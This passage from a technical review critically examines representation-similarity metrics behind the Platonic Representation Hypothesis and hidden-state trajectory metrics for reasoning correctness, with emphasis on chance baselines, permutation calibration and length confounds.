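If a photograph's three nearest neighbours are photographs 3, 7 and 9 in one network and 3, 8 and 9 in the other, that photograph contributes 2/3 to the score. The distances to those neighbours don't affect its contribution.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, for different purposes and even on different media are converging on one statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption both record the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should recover the same structure. Huh and colleagues expected scale to increase this convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks can get closer to the best representation, and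 networks tend toward simple solutions.

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks resembled each other more. To compare models across media, they gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then computed neighbour overlap with $k = 10$ for every pair of layers. The score for two models was the maximum over those pairs. Better language models had higher overlap with vision models, up to 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 out of 1 is a lot.

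According to their appendix, they first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They switched to a local metric because CKA also counts the similarity between a network's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. That argument is reasonable, but they chose the metric after seeing a result. The main evidence was therefore local from the start, although the hypothesis is about the whole representation.

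### Why unrelated networks score above zero

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found two ways in which larger models get higher similarity scores without being more similar.

One is width. Suppose two networks produce independent random vectors, with every coordinate having mean 0 and variance 1. The numerator of CKA is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared covariances between each coordinate of A and each coordinate of B. The covariances are zero on average, but their squares are not. Each has an expected value of $1/(n-1)$, and squares cannot cancel, so the sum over all $d_A \times d_B$ of them is

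$$\frac{d_A d_B}{n-1}.$$

When there are many more inputs than coordinates, the denominator is about $\sqrt{d_A d_B}$. CKA's baseline is therefore about $d/n$ for two networks of equal width $d$.

The approximation fails once $d$ approaches $n$, because CKA cannot exceed 1. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the exact average over all ways of mismatching the inputs:

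$$\frac{\sqrt{\text{PR}_A\,\text{PR}_B}}{n-1}, \qquad \text{PR} = \frac{(\sum_i K_{ii})^2}{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}.$$

The participation ratio, PR, is an effective number of dimensions. It equals 50 if the vectors vary equally along 50 directions and not at all along the rest. For Gaussian noise, the formula gives a baseline CKA of roughly $d/(n+d)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $d$ is the width. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated networks would score about 0.16 at width 192, 0.50 at width 1,024 and 0.89 at width 8,192. CKA approaches 1 because random vectors in very many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so both networks' similarity tables approach the same pattern, in which each input is similar only to itself. Real networks use far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which lowers their baselines, but by different amounts in different layers.

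Width also inflates CKA when the networks do share a signal. Gröger and colleagues prove that CKA between two noisy copies of the same signal goes to 1 as width grows with $n$ fixed, however weak the signal.

Neighbour overlap avoids this problem. If the networks are unrelated, each of the $k$ neighbours in A has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of being among the $k$ that B picks from the other $n-1$ inputs, so the expected overlap is $k/(n-1)$ at any width. For Huh and colleagues' data, that is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, well below 0.16.

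The other source of inflation is depth. Two models with $L_A$ and $L_B$ layers have $M = L_A L_B$ layer pairs, and the maximum score over more pairs is higher by chance. If each pair's score has mean $\mu$ and fluctuates by about $\sigma$, the expected maximum is at most $\mu + C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$ for some constant $C$, even if the pairs are correlated. If the scores were independent and normal, taking the maximum would raise the score by about one standard deviation for two 2-layer models and about four for two 128-layer models. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real increase is smaller. But deeper models are usually wider too, so the maximum is taken over scores that width has already inflated.

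### Calibrating the score and the search

The remedy is the permutation test on the maximum from the previous section, with a rescaled score added. It shuffles which caption goes with which image:

1. Compute the similarity for every layer pair with the true pairing, and record the maximum, $T$.
2. Shuffle the order of the inputs in model B, using the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Recompute every layer pair and record the maximum.
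4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are $K$ shuffled maxima. Gröger and colleagues use 200 to 500.
5. Sort these together with $T$, and take the value in position $(1-\alpha)(K+1)$, rounded up, as the threshold $\tau$.
6. Compute the p-value as before. The calibrated score is $(T-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or 0 if that is negative.

The same steps work without the maximum if each model has only one layer, but with several layers, the maximum has to be taken inside the loop. In simulations with unrelated noise, calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the highest score still gave scores that rose with depth.

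The table shows the true pairing and three of the 19 shuffles from an invented case with two layers in each model and $\alpha = 0.05$.

| | A1–B1 | A1–B2 | A2–B1 | A2–B2 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pairing | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Shuffle 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Shuffle 2 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Shuffle 3 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

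Suppose the largest of the 19 shuffled maxima is 0.29. The threshold is then 0.29, the 19th of the 20 sorted values. The p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, and the calibrated score is (0.42 − 0.29)/(1 − 0.29) = 0.18.

If we replace A with a larger model whose second layer has a higher effective dimension, the best true score rises to 0.50. But the shuffled maxima now reach 0.42, so the calibrated score falls to 0.08/0.58 = 0.14.

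### What vanished and what survived

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). For each metric, they computed the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration.

| Metric | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a similarity that fades with distance (RBF kernel) | 0.83 | 0.35 |
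| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity (how well one set of points rotates onto the other) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k = 100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

They conclude that global convergence largely disappears and that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and present it as a refinement of the Platonic one. It is a weaker claim, because networks can agree on neighbours without agreeing on everything else.

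Two features of the table call for caution. A correlation of 0.45 is weaker than 0.86 but not zero. Neighbour overlap was also almost certain to pass the test. Its baseline is about 0.01 for every pair of models, and if the 1,024 inputs behave independently, chance overlap varies by only about 0.001. Subtracting nearly the same small number from every score cannot remove a trend. The result does show that width and depth don't explain the trend in neighbour overlap, but the baseline formula, $k/(n-1)$, already made that likely.

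Gröger and colleagues also tested whether networks agree on how close neighbouring inputs are. They used the RBF version of CKA with a very narrow range, so that only very close inputs count as similar. The raw scores were near 1, but the calibrated scores were near 0 and mostly not significant. The low calibrated scores are weak evidence of disagreement, because such a narrow range makes nearly all inputs look unrelated in any network.

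*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test. It keeps the shared neighbours but gives each one less weight the more the two networks disagree about its distance. When a 10% disagreement cut the weight to 0.39, the average calibrated overlap fell to 39% of its original value. Reducing the weights was bound to lower the overlap, but the increase with model size also flattened as the penalty for disagreement got stricter. This supports the view that networks agree more on which inputs are close than on how close they are.

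### The case for global convergence

The main defence of global convergence comes from outside the group that proposed it. Shi and colleagues argue that calibration can remove a genuine trend in CKA. In the invented case above, for example, the highest true score belonged to layers A1 and B2, where chance gives about 0.15, but the threshold came from A2 and B2, where chance scores are much higher. Calibrating A1 and B2 alone, with a threshold of 0.16 for both models, gives 0.31 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger, so similarity still rises with model size. The p-value for the maximum is valid, but the calibrated maximum is a poor way to compare models whose layers have very different baselines.

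Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models, using the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend remained in Pythia, the one family where raw CKA grew faster than the largest chance baseline. With the layer fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. The paper concludes that global convergence remains an open question.

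Their evidence also has gaps. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have three sizes each, too few for any trend to be significant. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, contrary to their prediction. The result also depends on data preparation. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before normalizing each vector to length 1. Without the clipping, the mid-depth trends in BLOOMZ reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The surviving local trend is therefore less secure than its stability under calibration suggests.

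The two groups' results for unbiased CKA are also hard to reconcile. Unbiased CKA removes the width effect by formula, so its baseline is zero, and with 1,024 inputs chance moves it by only about 0.0014. Calibration should therefore barely change it. In Shi and colleagues' families, calibration changed the trend by at most 0.06, yet Gröger and colleagues report a drop from 0.65 to −0.01. Gröger and colleagues measured the trend across all families and against capability instead of size, but it isn't clear why that would produce such a large drop.

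You et al. defend a different kind of global agreement. They link all the inputs into a minimum spanning tree, the network of $n-1$ links with the smallest total length, and count the links that two models share. This overlap also grew with model size after calibration, and correlated at 0.968 with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs. But the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi et al. found that such links made up about 88% of the shared ones, so the metric mostly measures neighbour overlap with $k = 1$. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but their overlap had no established trend with model size.

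### Local compared with what?

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions whether the surviving agreement is local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are the nearest 1% of the data. In a collection that small, the nearest neighbour of a car photograph may be a photograph of any other car, because there is nothing closer. In a collection of millions, the nearest neighbour in a vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in a language model is a caption about the same make.

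Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 queries and enlarged the collection from which neighbours are drawn. With $k = 10$, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at 15 million items, while the overlap between models of the same medium stayed stable. The overlap across media also stayed stable when $k$ was set to 1% of the collection's size. Shi and colleagues accept the measurement but attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours lie closer to the query in a larger collection. On either account, the vision and language models share broad categories, but the evidence that they share finer detail is weak.

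The same figures show that a multiple of chance is a poor measure of agreement, because it rose nearly a thousandfold while agreement fell to a seventeenth of its former level. An overlap of 0.135 among 1,024 items is about 14 times chance. An overlap of 0.008 among 15 million is about 12,000 times chance, because chance is only 10 in 15 million. Koepke and colleagues put the ratio at about 800.

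### Each null answers its own question

Shuffling the pairing is one way to build a case with nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several others, most of which need no retraining. Each removes something different, so a metric's real score can exceed its score on one of these controls but not on another.

| Null | What it removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairings | The match between A's inputs and B's | Do the two networks agree about these inputs at all? |
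| Shuffled labels | The link between each answer and its label | Is the metric related to the label at all? |
| Random weights | Everything the network learned | Does the finding need training, or do the architecture and inputs suffice? |
| One block with new random weights | What that block learned | Does the finding depend on this part of the network? |
| Random rotation of the hidden states | The meaning of individual coordinates | Does the finding depend on particular neurons? |
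| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network learned later | Did the finding appear along with the ability it is supposed to explain? |

A rotated network is a useless baseline for CKA, norms and angles, because rotation doesn't change their values.

To get a null score for a metric that is supposed to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, researchers usually shuffle the labels. People often overlook that this also breaks the link between correctness and other properties of the answers, such as length. If incorrect answers are longer and the metric follows length, it will easily beat the null just by tracking length. Researchers can keep the link between length and correctness in the null by shuffling labels only among answers of similar length.

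A harder test is to randomize the network's weights, and the BERT probes in the previous section failed it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar failures of other methods. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly drove a decision, can still look plausible when the weights are random. Sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into separate features, find apparently interpretable features in random transformers.

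The random network is also a limited null, because a trained network differs from it in almost every respect, including the size of its vectors and how many directions they use. A metric that scores higher on the trained network may be reflecting any of those differences. A partly trained checkpoint is a closer comparison because it already has most of the generic properties of a trained network. If a metric for reasoning is just as high at a checkpoint that cannot yet reason, the metric probably measures something else.

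### Why beating a null is not enough

In Gröger and colleagues' data, all 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model showed significant agreement on both CKA and neighbour overlap, whatever the models' sizes. Most had a p-value of about 0.002, the lowest that 500 shuffles can give. A significant result is evidence that the pairing of images with captions makes a difference, but almost any shared information is enough to produce one. Two networks might both group beach scenes together because they represent beaches, or because one groups blue images and the other groups captions containing the word "sea". Shuffling the captions destroys both kinds of agreement, so the p-value doesn't distinguish between them.

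*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in the philosophy of mind. If a mental state occurs when someone sees a horse, and also when they see a cow in the dark, we can't tell from its occurrence alone whether it represents "horses" or "horses or cows in the dark". The paper argues that the metrics behind the Platonic hypothesis have the same problem, because they measure only what varies together. It suggests studying how networks use their representations in tasks. For the beach scenes, a researcher could start with blue images that contain no sea and captions that describe a beach without naming it, because the two explanations predict different neighbours for these.

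## Do the shapes of reasoning trajectories reveal good reasoning, or only its length?

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long reasoning trace before it answers. Some traces run to 2,000 tokens and others to 20,000, and the longer ones tend to end in wrong answers more often. If a metric of the trajectory across tokens changes with the number of tokens, it will therefore separate right answers from wrong ones to some degree, regardless of how the model reasoned. Measures of velocity and curvature across layers avoid this problem because every token passes through the same number of layers.

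### Three measures of movement

Vilas, Yousefi and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Traces*, proposed three metrics for predicting whether a trace leads to a correct answer, which they call Latent-Trajectory signals. They cut each trace into $N$ blocks of 500 tokens and average the hidden states within each block. At any one layer, this gives a series of vectors $\tilde{h}^{(1)}, \dots, \tilde{h}^{(N)}$. The drift $u = \tilde{h}^{(N)} - \tilde{h}^{(1)}$ is the straight-line movement from the first block to the last, and the update $v^{(n)} = \tilde{h}^{(n)} - \tilde{h}^{(n-1)}$ is the movement between neighbouring blocks. The metrics are

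$$\text{Net} = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{N}, \qquad \text{Cumulative} = \sum_{n=2}^{N}\lVert v^{(n)}\rVert, \qquad \text{Aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n=2}^{N}\frac{v^{(n)}\cdot u}{\lVert v^{(n)}\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert},$$

each averaged over all layers. Net Change measures how far the state ends from where it began, Cumulative Change how far it travelled on the way, and Aligned Change how closely the individual updates point towards the end.

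Vilas and colleagues tested three open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-14B. The problems were 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), 30 competition mathematics problems (AIME 2025) and 180 puzzles about finding the shortest tour through a set of points. Each model produced five traces per problem.

| Metric | Mean AUROC | Range over the nine model–dataset pairs | Rank correlation with correctness |
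|---|---|---|---|
| Net Change | 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.92 | +0.28 |
| Cumulative Change | 0.74 | 0.66 to 0.95 | −0.38 |
| Aligned Change | 0.73 | 0.64 to 0.91 | +0.32 |

The AUROC for Cumulative Change uses the metric with its sign reversed, because high values were associated with wrong answers. The best result for each metric comes from Qwen3 on the 30 competition problems, where the five traces for each problem are not independent. The individual correlations also need rechecking, because all eight in the appendix for Phi-4 on the tour puzzles match those for the DeepSeek model on AIME to within 0.001.

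For comparison, the size of the steps across layers had a mean AUROC of 0.58, and the gap between the model's scores for its two most likely answer tokens had a mean AUROC of 0.59. Vilas and colleagues conclude that correct reasoning makes larger and more directed shifts than incorrect reasoning.

### What length does on its own

To find out how much of this length could explain, consider trajectories that involve no reasoning. Suppose a state takes $N$ steps of equal length $s$ in independent random directions. The path length is $Ns$. The expected squared displacement is $Ns^2$, by the same argument that gave a norm of $\sqrt{L}$ after $L$ random layers, so the state typically ends about $s\sqrt{N}$ from its start. Directness, the net displacement divided by the path length, is therefore about

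$$\frac{s\sqrt{N}}{Ns} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

A random path of 100 steps has a directness of about 0.10, and one of 400 steps has a directness of about 0.05. The longer path looks half as direct, although the same process produced both.

Block averages may instead vary around a fixed mean, each independent of the others. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any two such averages are about the same distance $s$ apart, including the first and the last. Net Change is then $s/N$, which falls as the trace gets longer, and Cumulative Change is $(N-1)s$, which rises.

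Aligned Change takes one more step. The updates add up to the drift, so if they all have length $s$,

$$\text{Aligned} = \frac{1}{N-1}\cdot\frac{\left(\sum_n v^{(n)}\right)\cdot u}{s\,\lVert u\rVert} = \frac{\lVert u\rVert}{(N-1)\,s}.$$

This is the net displacement divided by the path length, so with equal steps Aligned Change is the same as directness. For independent blocks it equals $1/(N-1)$.

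The table compares short and long traces, with $s = 1$.

| Path | Blocks | Net Change | Cumulative Change | Aligned Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent blocks | 10 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Independent blocks | 40 | 0.03 | 39 | 0.03 |
| Random walk | 10 | 0.30 | 9 | 0.33 |
| Random walk | 40 | 0.16 | 39 | 0.16 |
| Straight line | 10 | 0.90 | 9 | 1 |
| Straight line | 40 | 0.98 | 39 | 1 |

If wrong answers have longer traces, both kinds of random path give correct answers a higher Net Change, a lower Cumulative Change and a higher Aligned Change. Vilas and colleagues reported differences in the same three directions. They divide Net Change by $N$ to control for length, but this works only if displacement grows in proportion to $N$, as it does on a straight line. For independent blocks, displacement doesn't depend on length, so dividing by $N$ introduces a dependence on length.

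Length could also account for the size of the effect. AUROC depends only on how a metric ranks the traces, so a metric that always falls as length rises has exactly the same AUROC as length. None of this proves that length produced the results. Real trajectories may not resemble these models, and correct traces might also be more direct than incorrect ones of the same length.

### Did the original results survive a length check?

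*Tracing the Traces* does not compare complete traces of equal length or adjust the scores for length statistically. It does include a baseline that picks the shortest of the five answers to each problem. On average, this baseline was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than taking the majority answer, while selecting answers with the trajectory metrics was 2.6 points more accurate. Vilas and colleagues conclude from the baseline's result that length is an unreliable guide.

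However, the two selection rules differ in more than the metric. The shortest-answer rule always picks one trace. The rule for the trajectory metrics accepts a trace only if its score passes a threshold tuned on 30% of the data, and otherwise returns the majority answer. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to token counts. Both rules choose among answers to one problem, so their results also tell us little about the AUROCs, which pool traces from different problems. In that pool, a long trace may mainly indicate a hard problem.

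A better check comes from an experiment on how early the metrics become useful. Vilas and colleagues recomputed Net and Cumulative Change every 500 tokens, using only the text so far. Within the first 4,000 tokens, the AUROC could exceed 0.6. All traces still running at 4,000 tokens have eight blocks, so differences in $N$ cannot separate them. The match in length is imperfect if some traces have already ended, but the result is still evidence of a signal beyond length, though a weaker one than the full-trace figures suggest. The AUROC generally rose as the traces went on, which could mean that the later text was informative or that differences in length had begun to affect the metrics.

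Furuya and Tanimura compared their hidden-state metric with the number of generated tokens, using five reasoning models on five sets of problems. In 16 of the 25 combinations, token count alone predicted correctness at least as well as the metric. For Qwen3-8B on GPQA Diamond, token count had an AUROC of 0.68, while Vilas and colleagues' three metrics scored between 0.64 and 0.67 on the same questions with Qwen3-14B. The models differ in size, so this comparison is rough, but it shows that length is a competitive predictor of correctness.

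Furuya and Tanimura's metric averages the movement per token, so it doesn't automatically grow with length. They found more movement in correct traces. This can be compatible with the negative sign for Cumulative Change, which is a total, because correct traces can move more per step and still move less overall because they take fewer steps. The steps also differ, since one study compares single tokens and the other compares averages of 500. When Furuya and Tanimura sorted traces from Qwen3-4B on a mathematics benchmark into bands of similar length, their metric still predicted correctness within the bands. This partly controls for length, but length still varies within each band, and the test covers only one model and one benchmark.

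### What changes after correcting for length

Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) focused on length in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*. They studied how the shape of a trajectory changes as problems get harder, and whether training a model to reason affects this change. They compared six reasoning models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families with baselines, which were ordinary instruction-following models of the same family and size. Two of the reasoning models share a baseline, so the study covers eleven models.

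The models attempted 1,500 problems: 500 programming problems from the competition site Codeforces, 500 from the mathematics benchmark MATH, and 500 satisfiability puzzles, which ask whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Each model attempted each problem five times.

Existing difficulty labels for these problems are coarse or not comparable, so Gjølbye and colleagues estimated difficulty from the success rates of 32 models. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, in which model $j$ solves problem $i$ with probability

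$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j - b_i)}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability and $b_i$ is the problem's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model succeeds half the time. Fitting the formula to all the results in one domain estimates the difficulty of every problem in that domain. These estimates had rank correlations of 0.55 with Codeforces ratings, 0.42 with MATH levels and 0.56 with the number of logical clauses in the puzzles. They barely changed when any one model was left out.

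Gjølbye and colleagues sampled the hidden state every ten tokens at five layers, using only the working before the final answer, and computed directness. They then fitted a regression on length, separately for each model and layer:

$$\bar{D}_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log N_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $\bar{D}_i$ is the average directness over the attempts at problem $i$, and $N_i$ is the average number of tokens. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ is how much more direct the traces for that problem are than the model's traces of that length usually are. The final result is the rank correlation between this residual and difficulty.

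On Codeforces, the median correlation between problem difficulty and trajectory directness across the six reasoning models was −0.73 before correcting for length and +0.41 after, and the sign changed for all six. Harder problems had less direct trajectories, but those trajectories were more direct than their length would predict.

| Domain | Reasoning models, corrected | Baselines, corrected |
|---|---|---|
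| Codeforces | +0.41 | −0.04 |
| MATH | +0.05 | −0.11 |
| Satisfiability | +0.26 | +0.24 |

Outside programming, the results are weaker. In mathematics, the correlation ends up near zero for the reasoning models and remains slightly negative for the baselines, so the paper's description of a reversal in all three domains is generous. In satisfiability, the correlation is positive, but the baselines show it too, so it has little to do with reasoning training.

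The study's second metric, curvature variability, is the standard deviation of curvature along the trace. The curvature at a point is the reciprocal of the radius of the circle through three consecutive states. On Codeforces, the metric's corrected correlation with difficulty was −0.52 for reasoning models and about zero for baselines, so the sharpness of the bends in the reasoning models' traces varied less on harder problems. In satisfiability, the correlation was −0.07 for both groups.

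### How robust is the reversal?

Several checks support the programming result. The corrected correlation was positive at all five layers in the reasoning models, and it hardly changed when Gjølbye and colleagues altered the rule for where the working ends. The correlation was +0.40 among correct attempts and +0.10 among incorrect ones. Shuffling the difficulties among the problems produced correlations far from the real ones. For one model, the correlation was 0.51 with thirty attempts per problem and averaged 0.44 with random sets of five attempts.

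The form of the length correction matters much more. Suppose directness is exactly $1/\sqrt{N}$, so it depends only on length. Traces of 100, 400, 1,600 and 6,400 steps then have directness 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and 0.0125. The best straight line in $\log N$ leaves residuals of +0.010, −0.011, −0.008 and +0.009, so the longest trace looks more direct than expected only because the line doesn't fit the curve. Regressing $\log D$ on $\log N$ would make every residual zero.

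Gjølbye and colleagues tried three alternatives to their main correction and measured the rank correlation between each one's results for directness and the main results. Regressing on $N^{-1/2}$, the right form for a random walk, gave a correlation of 0.96. The log-log version, which fits any power of $N$, gave −0.003. Comparing problems within bins of similar length, which requires no formula, gave −0.62, though this result may be biased because wide bins leave some length differences in place. Still, the two alternatives that assume least about how directness varies with length did not reproduce the main results.

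These figures are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the gap between reasoning models and baselines remains under all four corrections. If all six reasoning models ranked above all five baselines under two corrections, the agreement across those eleven models would be at least 0.5. Either the two groups overlapped in rank under some corrections, or the agreement figures cover a different set of results.

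Curvature variability was more consistent across the corrections, but its median on Codeforces still ranged from −0.50 to −0.02. It also remained moderately correlated with length after the main correction, so its consistency may come partly from the remaining length effect.

Another experiment shows how noisy the corrected correlation is. Gjølbye and colleagues pushed one model's hidden states along the direction from which a probe could read difficulty, and along two control directions, at nine strengths. None of the directions produced a steady change in the corrected correlation. At strength zero, all three conditions amount to running the unmodified model, yet the correlations were 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32, so a difference of 0.2 can arise without any intervention. Removing the difficulty direction from the trajectories also had no effect, but that test was unlikely to detect one, because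 removing one direction out of 3,584 barely changes any distance.

In the four models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1, the link between difficulty and corrected directness was strongest where the written reasoning contained more changes of strategy and more expressions of doubt. A direct path through the hidden states evidently does not mean a direct argument in the text. Gjølbye and colleagues say their corrected statistics do not measure the quality of reasoning, and the study relates them to difficulty, not to whether an answer is correct.

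### Traces that all have the same length

Some models take a fixed number of reasoning steps, so the length of their reasoning doesn't vary. In a method called Coconut, instead of writing out its reasoning, a model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input a set number of times before writing its answer. In *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) used this method to train GPT-2, a small early language model, to solve school mathematics problems with six hidden steps per trace. They compared the shapes of correct and incorrect traces.

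The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations (Cohen's $d$) and the AUROC that difference would imply if the scores were normally distributed.

| Metric | Difference | p-value | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread around the trace's centre | 0.17 | 0.023 | 0.55 |
| Total turning | −0.10 | 0.161 | 0.53 |
| Similarity of neighbouring states | −0.13 | 0.074 | 0.54 |
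| Straightness | 0.04 | 0.637 | 0.51 |

Straightness is the same metric as directness, and it is not useful here. Only the spread is significant, and it would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for four tests. Wang and colleagues call the spread "compactness", although a high value means that the states are far apart. At one point they mistakenly describe correct traces as more concentrated, even though those traces have the higher values.

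The differences were larger in one subset, where the spread differed by 1.14 standard deviations. This subset contained only traces that a classifier trained on the same hidden states had judged correctly at every step. Selecting them favours traces in which correct and incorrect reasoning look different, so the larger gap is not independent evidence. For a difference of that size, the p-value of 0.022 also implies a tiny sample, roughly twenty traces if the groups were equal.

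We would expect this result if length explained the success of shape metrics elsewhere, but other explanations are possible. GPT-2 got only about 31% of the problems right, and each trajectory had only six points, which limits how much its shape can vary. The training objective also depended directly on only the final text, not the hidden steps. When Wang and colleagues replaced the hidden steps entirely with noise, the share of problems with a correct answer among five attempts fell from 39% to 13%, so GPT-2 could get some answers right without those steps.

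The hidden states did, however, contain information about correctness that did not show up in the four shape metrics. A classifier trained on the hidden states to predict whether the final answer was correct identified 76% of correct traces and 73% of incorrect ones, though some of that may come from recognising hard problems. Wang and colleagues call this performance poor because most of the traces it labelled correct were wrong, but that is partly because only 18% of the traces in the test set were correct.

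### Do correct and incorrect reasoning scale differently?

If shape matters beyond length, correct and incorrect traces of the same length should differ. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) claim in *Beyond Scalars* that they do and that the difference follows a law. They model the hidden state as a particle with steady drift and random noise. If drift dominates, displacement grows in proportion to the number of tokens $T$. If noise dominates, the particle follows a random walk and displacement grows as $\sqrt{T}$. On a plot of log displacement against log length, the slope would be 1 when drift dominates and 0.5 when noise does.

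Jiang and colleagues generated 16 traces per question with DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B on six benchmarks, grouped the traces by length and averaged the displacement in each group. The slope of displacement against length was about 0.82 for correct traces and 0.53 for incorrect ones. They conclude that correct reasoning makes directed progress while incorrect reasoning wanders at random.

Two different slopes would be good evidence against a pure length effect, but the way the study measures displacement weakens it. The study first projects the hidden states onto eight directions, which it chose using the correctness labels because steps vary more along them in correct traces than in incorrect ones. This choice favors larger displacements in correct traces. That doesn't directly explain the steeper slope, since a random walk has a slope of 0.5 whatever its step size, but the same plot in directions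 chosen without labels would be more convincing.

The appendix says that each group includes traces within 10,000 tokens of its centre, but the centres are only 200 tokens apart. Neighbouring groups would then share nearly all their traces, so 10,000 may be a misprint for 100. The analysis also pools six benchmarks. If the longest traces come mostly from benchmarks where hidden states move further, the slope reflects the mix of benchmarks as well as how displacement grows with length.

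The claimed growth is also surprisingly large. The groups run from 200 to 16,000 tokens, and a slope of 0.82 over that 80-fold range implies that displacement grows about 36-fold. The distance between two hidden states cannot exceed the sum of their norms, so growth this large would require either that long traces end in states far larger in those eight directions than short traces do, or that short traces end almost where they began. Plotting the norm of the final state against length would settle this. If hidden states varied around a fixed mean, the slope would be zero for both groups.

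The slopes also don't require two separate kinds of reasoning. With both drift and noise, the expected squared displacement has the form $aT^2 + bT$, which can give any slope between 0.5 and 1, depending on the balance between drift and noise. Correct traces could just have somewhat more drift.

Jiang and colleagues also tested a classifier that combines displacement per token with curvature. When they grouped the traces by number of reasoning steps, its AUROC was 0.78 for up to four steps, 0.75 for five to eight and 0.77 for more than eight. This makes it less likely that the classifier only counts steps. But its performance could still depend on length in tokens, because a step can contain any number of tokens and the last group has no upper limit.

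### When to adjust for length

Whether to adjust for length depends on why length and the metric are related. Part of the relation is arithmetic, because Cumulative Change grows whenever a block is added. Removing that effect loses no information about the reasoning. One way to remove it is to shuffle the blocks of each trace many times and use the average directness of the shuffled versions as that trace's null baseline. Shuffling keeps the states and the number of blocks but destroys the order of the blocks. However, this corrects only for the behaviour of independent blocks, and a long random walk would still exceed its baseline by more than a short one.

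The quality of the reasoning can also affect the length of the trace. A model that gets stuck may try one approach after another, which produces both a wandering trajectory and a long trace. In that case, adjusting for length removes part of the effect that the metric is supposed to detect.

Adjusting for length can even create a correlation that was not there. Suppose hard problems and wandering by the model both make traces longer, and the two are unrelated. Among traces of equal length, those for hard problems must then contain less wandering, because difficulty already accounts for much of their length.

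To see how large this effect can be, let difficulty $d$ and wandering $w$ be independent with variance 1, let $\log N = d + w$, and let directness be $-w - \log N$. The correlation between directness and difficulty is −0.45. Regressing directness on $\log N$ leaves a residual of $(d-w)/2$, whose correlation with difficulty is +0.71. The sign reverses, as it did on Codeforces, even though harder problems cause no less wandering in this model. There is no evidence that this happened in Gjølbye and colleagues' data, but a reversal after correction does not by itself show that harder problems make a model reason more directly.

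For someone who only wants to flag wrong answers, length is a legitimate clue and is easy to measure. To find out whether the metric adds anything, they can compare a predictor that uses length alone with one that uses both length and the metric, testing each on new answers. If the second is no better, they have no reason to record the hidden states.

Testing a claim about the shape of reasoning requires comparable traces. Cutting every trace at the same early token removes the arithmetic effect without selecting on final length, as long as few traces have ended by then. Comparing correct and incorrect answers to the same problem also holds difficulty fixed. Vilas and colleagues already have five traces for every problem and scores at fixed token counts, so they could run this test without generating new text.

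## Does starting from a theory solve the problem?

The shape metrics in the previous section rest on an intuition that good reasoning moves in a fairly straight line. Researchers can instead derive a metric from a theory of how networks learn. Two well-known attempts to do this had very different results. In one, researchers took the quantity to measure from information bottleneck theory and then looked for a way to compute it. In the other, they first worked out how a small network performs its task and then built metrics from the steps they had found.

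### The information bottleneck

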